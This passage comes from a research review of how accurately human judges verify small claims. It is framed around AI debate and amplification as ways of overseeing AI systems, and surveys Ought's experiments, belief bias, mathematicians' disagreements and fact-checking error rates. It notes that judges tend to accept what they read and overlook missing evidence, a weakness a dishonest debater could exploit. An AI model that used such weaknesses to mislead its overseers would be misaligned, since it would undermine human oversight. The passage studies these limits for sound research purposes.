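| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Ought chose the settings in the top row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Choosing settings this way makes accuracy look higher than it would be on new data. It produced 55 per cent accuracy even when judges saw only the main claim, and 65 per cent when they saw quotes supporting the main claim directly, without subclaims. The difference between that 65 per cent and the 69 per cent with subclaims could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding subclaims helped.

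In the 25th-percentile row, half of the true claims survived, and a tree had about four steps. If errors on different steps were independent, each step passed roughly 84 per cent of the time. Judges may have recognised sound steps more often than that, because some steps deserved to fail after the expert had built them badly.

### Disagreement and a lean towards yes

Judges who saw the same step often gave very different answers. Averaging their answers would not have been enough to fix this, because the average was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims convinced nearly all the judges, but judges never agreed as widely that a false claim was false.

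The judges therefore made random errors and also shared a bias towards accepting what they read. This helps to explain why the best settings left the decision to the most sceptical judge. In 24 of the 25 false arguments, at least one person rated at least one step at 23 per cent or less. A majority vote would have overruled many of these people. However, the same rule also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

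Some of the disagreement may have come from the experiment itself. Ought suspected that the task was unclear to participants and suggested trying a simpler one, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and some people judged several steps of the same tree. But the experts picked claims they thought a small tree could support, so harder claims might have produced worse results.

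### Two false arguments that passed

Ought studied the mistakes made at the 25th-percentile setting, where nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. (That is one more mistake than the 59 per cent in the table implies.)

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes, from Ebert's review, called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was describing immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college. But the evidence for their age was scattered through the review, and the opposing expert had only 200 characters of quotes to convey it. Ought describes a general pattern in which the quotes alone make the claim more than 60 per cent likely, but the whole review makes it less than 10 per cent likely. A judge who answered 60 per cent would have interpreted the quotes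 sensibly but still been wrong about the film.

Another argument claimed that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad the film's political statement had reached audiences around the world. According to the subclaims, the review emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its charged reception, and expressed excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these establishes that the politics was what the reviewer wanted people to see, although together they seem to prove the claim. The reviewer in fact wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because no sentence in the review states what the reviewer left unsaid.

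Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false arguments that passed. Every quote was genuine, so the experiment can't show whether people overlook false evidence less often. It does show that certifying the quotes leaves judges with the difficult job of noticing what the quotes don't support. In a debate, the opponent could explain the problem in a sentence: "He admires the art, not the politics." Ought proposed letting the opposing expert make claims as well as supply quotes, but had not yet tried it. In the later debates about hidden stories, opponents could write freely, but honest ones sometimes left out the evidence that mattered.

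True claims failed for a related reason, which is that evidence spread across a whole paragraph is hard to fit into a small tree. One review describes a film's heroine putting up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does. For eight of the 12 true claims that failed, mistakes by the expert who built the tree also contributed substantially.

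### When the conclusion is believable

Psychologists have tested people on single inferences that logic alone can settle. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises. In one, the premises are roughly that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could both be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe.

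Students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England read arguments of this kind, usually inside a short passage about current affairs. They had to assume the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they accepted the conclusion. The last column, calculated from the others, gives their accuracy on single inferences.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Right overall |
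|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% | 59% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% | 68% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% | 68% |

Students were right about 90 per cent of the time when logic and belief agreed, and between 27 and 48 per cent when the two conflicted. Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often they conflict, which was half the time here and might be less often in ordinary arguments.

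This is systematic error on a very small claim, and a majority vote would make it worse. Choosing better judges may also be hard. In the third experiment, each student saw two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 students who accepted one of these arguments, nine also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. Judging one argument correctly therefore barely predicted whether a student would judge the other correctly.

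Evans and colleagues also recorded the students' explanations. In the second experiment, 25 students mentioned both premises when explaining their answer to a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of them had answered correctly. Only five of the 23 who didn't mention both had answered correctly. Some of the explanations may have been rationalisations, but a debate could require judges to restate the premises before they answer, which would be easy to test.

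Telling people to be logical is less promising. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, but the bias remained. *Debiasing by instruction* reports the same result in its first experiment, although an earlier study had found that such instructions helped. Later work, including *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001), also found the bias.

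Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion, or they may misunderstand "necessarily follows" and accept any conclusion that the premises don't rule out. In a debate, an opponent could help with both problems by describing a world in which every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. The syllogism experiments included no opponent, so they can't show how many students would have changed their minds after hearing one.

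Many leaf claims are also less clear-cut than syllogisms. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories of reasoning based on probability do not need a sharp contrast between logic and belief. What a judge already knows about a conclusion is legitimate evidence of how likely it is, but can mislead the judge about whether a particular step supports it. A scheme in which judges check individual steps therefore has to make clear which of these two questions they should answer.

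### Proofs that divide mathematicians

Even professional mathematicians disagree about whether an argument holds. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a supposed proof in undergraduate calculus, and they disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

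The researchers then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the proof a reason that others had given for rejecting it. Most of them didn't change their minds. Debate relies on judges responding to good objections, so this result could count against it, though the mathematicians may have understood the objection and thought it didn't matter. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. If they are right, some of the disagreement was about what a proof must contain rather than whether a step was true.

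Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked mathematicians' eye movements as they read and also found apparent disagreement about short proofs. However, the disagreement seems to be concentrated in unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but there was a strong consensus about typical proofs. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual ones. This is encouraging because a judge who can tell that a claim is contested can say so instead of guessing.

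*How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports that experts often give an argument the benefit of the doubt when it comes from a source they trust. This habit saves time when reading a respected journal, but it would serve experts badly when judging a debate, where one of the two sources may be lying.

Rejecting a bad proof is also easier than finding what is wrong with it. Weber (2008) describes an experiment in which 13 mathematics undergraduates assessed a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. Their accuracy would therefore fall from 46 to 15 per cent if a correct verdict also needed a sound reason. Computers can now check proofs written in a formal language, but most leaf claims can't be written that way.

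### How often experts find the flaw

The debate experiments after Ought's let judges read whole transcripts, so they can't confirm Ought's results for isolated steps. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence. It contains five collections of long answers to difficult questions, some sound and some flawed, with experts' notes on the errors. The questions cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language.

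Some of the errors are mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4 made on medical exam questions, which the researchers chose mainly because GPT-4 got them wrong. Others come from asking models to defend both answers to a question or to add a bug to a working program. For the science questions, experts, most with doctorates, reviewed flawed solutions and rewrote many of them to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web.

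For several collections, the researchers compared one expert's assessment with another's. The first column below shows how often experts correctly classified an item as sound or flawed. The second shows how often they identified the same error in a flawed item. The researchers used an AI model to check whether two descriptions of an error matched.

| What the experts checked | Sound or flawed | Same error |
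|---|---|---|
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 91% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 92% | 87% |
| Sentences about law | 90% | 59% |
| Whole answers to hard medical questions | 58% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Arguments that are right about a program but reason badly | – | 26% |

The first three rows measure accuracy on single sentences, and they are the most favourable results here for the idea that people can check small claims. But the experts had advantages over Ought's judges, because they knew the subject and could read the whole argument. The test also left out every sentence where the original reviewers disagreed about whether there was a problem. Recchia and colleagues report in the longer version of the paper that these made up 16 per cent of the Lojban sentences and about 20 per cent of those on surgery and law. Accuracy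 might well have been lower if they had been included.

The medical answers were much harder to judge. Clinicians recognised 92 per cent of the sound answers but only 44 per cent of the flawed ones. Judgements in law and Lojban also leaned towards acceptance, but less strongly. The legal expert accepted 96 per cent of sound sentences and caught 82 per cent of flawed ones, and the figures for Lojban were 99 and 87 per cent.

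The task was hard partly because doctors disagreed about the right answers. The clinicians who wrote the original notes could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the exam's answer key only 51 to 59 per cent of the time. Most had trained in Britain, while the exam was American. The researchers dropped the questions on which neither clinician agreed with the key, but the rest were still hard. The best AI model in the 2026 tests identified the expert's error in 80 per cent of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34 per cent for the clinicians.

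For the science and mathematics collections, the "expert" used for comparison was an AI model that had seen the correct solution, so those scores don't show how well people find errors in those subjects.

Experts did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Usually only one of the two programmers noticed any flaw. This resembles the students' willingness to accept bad arguments for believable conclusions, although the score may also be low because the programmers disagreed about what counts as an error. Accepting a bad argument for a true conclusion does little harm on its own. A dishonest debater needs the judge to accept a bad argument for a false conclusion that looks true. None of the errors in these collections came from an AI system trained to win debates.

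## How often people err when they check single facts

Most of the data on how well people settle single claims comes from attempts to measure how often language models make things up. Researchers split a model's text into atomic claims, people or programs check each claim against a source, and the model's score is the share of claims the source supports. The same data show how often the human checkers disagree or make mistakes. These checkers work unaided, and nobody argues for either side. The figures are for single claims, except where people judged a whole answer.

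### Splitting a text into facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people and had human raters check the results against Wikipedia. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia named three television programmes she had appeared in, and it became eight atomic claims, such as "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". The raters found support for four and none for two. They marked the other two irrelevant, because those only added detail to the unsupported ones. For a text y, the score is

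f(y) = (atomic claims in y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic claims in y)

so this sentence would score 50 per cent. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent in 2023.

Whole sentences are harder to score than single facts because they often mix supported and unsupported claims, as 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences did. A rater would have to call such a sentence partly supported, and raters may differ on what that means.

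The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. A later open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), makes the same assumptions. Biographies fit them fairly well, but researchers now apply the method to harder texts. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses it on expert-level research reports, and also checks sentences without their own citations by tracing them to a source cited earlier.

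Splitting an answer into single claims can introduce errors too. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE, a fact-checking program from Google DeepMind, had extracted from chatbot answers. The annotators found 12.7 per cent of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer discussed what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20 to 50 per cent or more, but left out the condition about demand. A rater could judge that claim correctly and still be wrong about the answer. The same could happen in a debate if someone words the leaf claim carelessly.

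### The error rate that SAFE implies

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which splits a text into claims, searches Google for each one and uses a language model to decide whether the results support it. They compared SAFE's verdicts with those of the human raters who had worked on FActScore. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the verdicts matched on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 mismatches, SAFE was right in 76.

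If SAFE was right in 76 per cent of the mismatches, which made up 28 per cent of all claims, the raters were wrong about at least 21 per cent of claims. The true figure could be higher, because this excludes any claims that both SAFE and the raters got wrong.

The small sample of 100 makes little difference. The sample puts SAFE's share of correct verdicts between about 67 and 84 per cent, and the human error rate between 19 and 24 per cent.

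The bigger problem is that the raters checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web. A rater who rejected a true claim because Wikipedia didn't mention it was following the instructions. To estimate how often this happened, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence supporting 30 claims that their raters had rejected, all from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for three. The raters rejected about 27 per cent of all claims, so if one rejection in ten had this cause, it would explain only about 3 of the 21 percentage points. Some other mismatches may have been about relevance, since both SAFE and the raters could set a claim aside as irrelevant without deciding whether it was true.

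The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that SAFE might only be better than "an underpaid crowd worker". The raters were freelancers who listed fact-checking among their skills, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But checking a biography cost about $4, which at those rates pays for only 10 to 16 minutes of work. Each biography contained 34 claims on average, so the raters spent less than half a minute on each claim. Professional fact-checkers with more time might make far fewer mistakes.

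### Why agreement is not accuracy

To test their raters' consistency, Min and colleagues had two raters check the same biographies for a tenth of the data. The two agreed on 96 per cent of claims in biographies written by InstructGPT, 90 per cent for ChatGPT and 88 per cent for PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. Overall agreement was 91 per cent, which seems hard to reconcile with an error rate of one in five.

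Both figures could be right, because two raters who make the same mistake still agree. High agreement therefore doesn't rule out a high error rate. But if each claim has one right answer, at least one rater is wrong whenever the two disagree. If they disagree on 9 per cent of claims, the two raters' average error rate is at least 4.5 per cent.

If two raters were each wrong about 21 per cent of claims, and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 67 per cent. For the raters to agree on 91 per cent and still each be wrong about 21 per cent, they would have to make the same mistake on about 17 per cent of claims. Some of these shared mistakes would come from the limits of Wikipedia or from the instructions, and a judge with better sources would avoid them, but the rest would be systematic errors.

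Raters can also agree by chance. If two people each accept nine claims in ten at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Even an excellent kappa doesn't show that the answers are right. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with training in computer science sorted 300 claims from peer reviews of research papers into four classes, from supported to undetermined. Their kappa was about 0.96, which corresponds to agreeing on about 97 per cent of the claims. For a larger set of 800 claims, AI models assigned one set of labels using the authors' discussions with the reviewers and another using the papers themselves, and a person settled the models' disagreements. The two sets of labels matched on only 175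 claims. Annotators who all read the same source could therefore agree almost perfectly on labels that would change if they read a different one.

A model's apparent accuracy can also depend on whose labels are treated as correct. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8 per cent of 49 claims from AI search answers, then each labelled more claims alone. Three AI models matched the first annotator on 80 to 90 per cent of claims and the second on 90 to 95 per cent. The annotators labelled different claims, which may account for some of the gap. But one model, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

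### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in sources by giving human checkers full access to the web. After 40 minutes of training and 50 practice claims, three students checked 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the students' majority verdict on 84.5 per cent of claims, compared with 72 per cent in the original study. The change in sources can't explain the whole increase, because the texts were also different and a majority vote removes some individual slips. Still, the increase suggests that part of the one-in-five figure came from restricting the original raters to Wikipedia.

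All three students agreed on 685 of the 786 claims. On each of the other 101, one student was outvoted, so the average student differed from the majority on 4.3 per cent of claims. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of these disagreements and attributed 24 per cent to plain mistakes. Most of the others came from differences in interpretation or strictness, or from ambiguous wording. The 4.3 per cent doesn't include mistakes that a majority of the students made.

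In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested a task similar to judging a certified quote. Judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology read a sentence from an AI system's answer and a cited passage, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. They decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. They agreed with OpenAI's GPT-4o on only 56 per cent of 6,742 such pairs.

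Another person then judged a random sample of the disagreements from scratch, and agreed with the original judge in 31 per cent and with GPT-4o in 51 per cent. If this person was always right, which is a big assumption, the original judges were wrong about 30 per cent of all the pairs and GPT-4o about 22 per cent. The scale also makes these error rates look worse, because many of the disagreements involved partial support, the category that splitting sentences into atomic claims is meant to avoid. GPT-4o chose full support where the human judge chose none in only 5.9 per cent of all pairs.

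In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes in labels that other researchers already relied on. They collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document and a label showing whether the document supports the statement. Four AI models checked every statement. Five of the researchers then spent about four minutes examining each of the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and three AI judges found the model's reasoning sound. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

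The 117 mistakes are 6.7 per cent of the whole collection. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody rechecked the labels that the models accepted or those they disputed with weaker reasoning. Eleven of the 14 benchmarks came from the LLM-AggreFact collection. *Verify with Caution* (2025), which used LLM-AggreFact to test automatic fact-checkers, assumed that the collection's human labels were highly accurate and listed that assumption as a limitation.

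For *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked whether a cited page of a document supported a claim. They audited 914 cases in which a program had marked the citation as wrong and at least one AI checker disagreed. They found that 450 citations were correct and 355 were wrong, and they remained split on 109. These cases were unusually difficult, since the program and the AI checkers had already disagreed about them.

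The table compares the results for single claims and citations. "At least" marks a lower limit: the error rate could be much higher.

| Study | What people judged | Judges | Source they could use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Claims in biographies | Freelance fact-checkers | Wikipedia | At least 4.5%, from disagreement between raters |
| Wei and colleagues | Claims in biographies | The same fact-checkers | Wikipedia | About 21%, from a recheck of mismatches with SAFE |
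| Zhao and colleagues | Claims in biographies | Trained students | The whole web | At least 4.3% if the majority was right |
| Thakur and colleagues | Support for a sentence, on three levels | Trained judges | The cited passage | About 30%, from a recheck of mismatches with GPT-4o |
| Seo and colleagues | Support for a statement | Annotators of 14 benchmarks | The document | At least 6.7%, from a recheck of disputed labels |
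| Qian and colleagues | Support for a claim, disputed cases only | Two annotators | The cited page | At least 6%, from disagreement between annotators |

The two highest figures come from studies that rechecked a sample of mismatches and applied the result to all of them. The unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' study erred at a similar rate, judging about 75.1 per cent of single sentences correctly. The lower figures mostly come from studies that could detect only some of the mistakes. They therefore don't show that careful people err on only about 5 per cent of simple claims, although the students' results leave that possible for biographies.

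In amplification, a judge may need to settle ten small claims correctly to reach one conclusion. If errors are independent, raising the error rate on each claim from 5 to 21 per cent cuts the judge's chance of reaching that conclusion from 60 to 9 per cent.

### Missed errors and false alarms

A judge can miss an error by accepting an unsupported claim, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a supported one. When people have to find support in a source, false alarms seem to be more common. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, human judges found no support for 35 per cent of sentences, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-4o. The researchers found that the human judges had often overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of the passage. For example, one sentence called the singer Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas age-appropriate because both were 19. The judge found no support for this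 in the passage, although it gave both ages and used the same description.

The corrections by Seo and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their totals before and after the review imply that more than half of the 117 wrong labels were rejections of statements that the document supported. People looking for errors can also raise many false alarms. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers rechecked 108 passages marked as errors by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and agreed with only 45.3 per cent of the marks.

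People miss more errors when they have to find them for themselves in a long, fluent answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers whether whole answers contained factual errors, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers reported errors in 4.3 per cent of ordinary answers. The researchers, who checked a smaller sample more carefully, found errors in 20.3 per cent.

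Incomplete searching could explain both patterns. Someone who stops searching too soon will reject a sound claim if they were looking for support, or accept a faulty answer if they were looking for a mistake. A debate could reduce both errors, because the debaters do the searching and can quote what they find.

Some mistakes have other causes. Thakur and colleagues found that judges occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all. They suspected that the judges were relying on what they already knew about the subject. Quoting the passage more precisely might not prevent such mistakes.

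### Tone, time and fatigue

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people miss more errors in confident writing. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then compared the errors crowd workers reported with those the researchers found in a smaller sample. The last column shows the share of faulty answers that the crowd workers could have caught at most, assuming that every error they reported was real and that the smaller sample was typical.

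| Tone of the answer | Crowd workers reported an error | Researchers found an error | Largest share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are uncertain because they are consistent with samples of only 48 to 59 answers for each tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer facts that could be wrong, but that can't explain why crowd workers reported more errors in them. More complex language had no significant effect on how many errors the workers reported.

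In an earlier part of the study, crowd workers reported more factual errors in answers that responded to a different question from the one shown, even though they were supposed to judge factual accuracy separately from relevance. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion of an answer and let it influence their judgement of each kind of error. A judge who sees one leaf claim without the rest of the debate would have less basis for such an opinion.

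The crowd workers also had little time. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, they spent less than three minutes on two answers, looking for seven kinds of error in each, so many may not have looked up any facts.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), people chose between two long answers, one of which contained factual errors that the researchers had planted. Researchers knew the right answer for certain in few other studies. People called 18 per cent of the pairs a tie and picked the right answer in 76.8 per cent of the rest. If they had guessed on the ties, they would have been right on about 72 per cent of all pairs. These figures are for whole answers, and someone who missed the planted errors could still have guessed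 correctly.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue may explain why people did worse than their best AI system, but they didn't test this. None of these studies gave some raters more time than others to see whether those raters made fewer mistakes. Comparing the studies doesn't help much, because the raters who spent longer on each claim often had harder claims to check.

Debate allows more time for each leaf claim. Researchers could test how much that extra time would help by planting the same claims in different raters' work and varying the time allowed and whether the claims appear early or late in a session.

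## Whether a small claim has one right answer

Sometimes two careful people disagree about a small claim even though both have read it fairly, and neither has made a mistake that a better judge would avoid. An error rate still counts at least one of them as wrong, because it is calculated as if every claim were simply true or false. Plain mistakes explained only a minority of the disagreements that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, and the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment found some of the official answers completely arguable. Cutting a claim into smaller pieces doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse.

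### What splitting loses

Someone who wants atomic claims might split the sentence "Because he paid for expedited service last spring, he got his new passport quickly" into three claims.

| Claim | What the judge can't tell |
|---|---|
| He paid for expedited service last spring. | Who he is, and which year |
| He got a new passport. | Who he is, and when |
| It came quickly. | What came, and how fast counts as quick |

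A judge could probably have answered most of these questions from the text around the original sentence. Splitting the sentence also drops the word "because", so if the office was quick with everyone that spring, all three claims could be true and the sentence still false.

The name and date are easy to put back, as in "Daniel Reed got his new passport quickly in April 2026," but "quickly" is still vague. Sixteen days is quick compared with the ordinary service but too slow for someone who flies in twelve. Shortening the claim to "It was quick" doesn't make it clearer. Changing "quickly" to "within three weeks" gives the judge something to check, but the choice of three weeks may decide the answer.

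It also isn't obvious where to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. The sentence contains a claim about each state, but the claim about California could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produced 32.9.

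Extracted claims can be missing more than names. Of the incomplete claims that Liu and colleagues found in SAFE's output, 38 per cent had an ambiguous name or term, and 6 per cent left out one side of a comparison. Most of the rest had lost a condition. Each answer also contained, on average, 1.24 relationships, such as one event causing another, that none of the extracted claims included.

### When careful readers disagree

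Researchers have studied disagreement most closely in natural language inference, where people read one sentence, assume it is true and decide whether a second sentence follows. This is much like judging an inference step at the end of a debate. Researchers usually asked a few people and treated the majority answer as correct.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether that practice was sound. They took 100 pairs of short sentences from each of five collections and asked about 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, averaging 39 ratings each. If people disagree only because they are careless or unsure, the ratings for a pair should form a single cluster around one answer. For most pairs they did, but for 20 per cent the ratings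 fitted two clusters better, and the smaller cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had held back ten ratings per pair, and these generally fitted two clusters better too, so the second cluster was not due to chance in who answered.

One such pair depended on whether swatting something is always forceful, and another on whether a person who confesses to something must have done it. Neither question depends on knowledge that one side lacked.

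In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. Raters saw either two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, and the variance was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic, but disagreed after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, and fatigue may also have contributed, since longer texts are more tiring to read. Still, the result suggests that judges who read more of a debate won't necessarily agree more about what its last claim means.

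*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduces ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 answers for each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds of the items came from two standard test sets, SNLI and MNLI, and the researchers chose these because the original five annotators had split three to two. With 100 answers, the majority answer changed on 25 per cent of the SNLI items and 32 per cent of the MNLI items. These changes amount to about 4 and 5 per cent of the full test sets, which is a fairer guide to ordinary sentences.

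Two of their examples show why the size of a split matters. In one, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said this followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones said it might or might not be true, so five people had been too few. In the other, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the question is whether they are "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50. They correctly answered about 92 per cent of test items that had a clear answer, so carelessness could easily produce a vote of 93 to 7, but not an even split.

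### Separating mistakes from fair readings

Judges can disagree about a claim even when only one answer is reasonable. In sentences such as "She began the book", the reader has to supply the missing activity. Linguists call this *complement coercion*. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that annotators disagreed about inferences from such sentences even though usually only one answer was correct. The annotators had difficulty imagining a scenario other than the one that first came to mind. A debater could help by describing the alternative.

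*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell mistakes from genuine disagreement. Four annotators judged 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give more than one answer to an item, and they wrote a sentence explaining each answer. At least a month later, they read everybody's explanations, without names attached, and marked whether each made sense. The researchers counted an answer as a mistake if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

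In one item, the first sentence is that a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators judged whether a second sentence, that it can cost as much as $5, follows from it. One annotator answered that it does, then withdrew that answer. Another answered that the two sentences contradict each other and also withdrew, although two colleagues found the explanation reasonable. The remaining answer was that the text doesn't give a maximum price.

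The annotators began with 878 different answers to the 500 items, or 1.76 per item. They later judged 129 of their own answers to be mistakes, which left 1.50 per item. Counting only answers approved by at least two of the other three annotators left 1.28 per item. So a good deal of the disagreement was error, and seeing other people's reasons exposed it. This is encouraging for debate, which also gives the judge reasons on both sides. Some items still had more than one defensible answer, but the items had been picked for being contentious. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to separate how hard an item is from lasting differences between annotators, such as one being stricter than another.

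### Ambiguity in fact-checking

Claims about the world can be ambiguous even when everyone has the same source. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of a collection now called AmbiFC. It contains about 11,000 claims, made from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers read sections of Wikipedia articles and decided whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. They all agreed on 63,201 sections, but on 6,248, some thought the section supported the claim and others thought it refuted it.

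For 15 per cent of the claims, one section of the article supported the claim and another refuted it, usually because the answer depended on a place or a date. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in Britain and false in the United States. Other claims depended on a standard, such as the claim that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. The Wikipedia article said that the sweet kind has added basil, but it can't settle whether that makes it a different sausage.

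The first figure probably overstates the problem for debate, since people typing short questions into a search engine leave out the country because they know where they are. In their audit, Seo and colleagues found 159 ambiguous statements, 9.1 per cent of their collection, where the two people checking the statement disagreed or saw a debatable point.

| Source of the ambiguity | Share of the 159 | Example |
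|---|---|---|
| The document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | It gives only part of a person's name |
| The wording has several meanings or is vague | 29.6% | A key term depends on context |
| The reader needs outside knowledge | 20.1% | "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United |
| The numbers don't quite match | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | – |

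An opponent could clear up much of this by looking up a nickname or finding a fuller document. Vague wording and inexact numbers are harder to resolve, and together they account for about 63 statements, or 3.6 per cent of the collection. That is a low estimate because the researchers inspected only disputed labels. Before the audit, an AI model had also removed about 42 per cent of the original statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," as ambiguous or uncheckable when read alone. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the full benchmarks.

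How often a small claim is ambiguous depends greatly on the kind of claim. The audit found one ambiguous statement among 90 from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and 14 among 100 from ExpertQA, a collection of answers to experts' questions. Ambiguity is almost absent for names and places. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), two annotators examined 500 confident mistakes that language models had made on short factual questions. Only five were due to ambiguity. In three of these, the answer was more or less specific than the official one, and the other two involved an unlisted nickname. Quotes from film reviews, like those in Ought's experiment, are at the other extreme, because the judge has to decide how literally to take a figure of speech.

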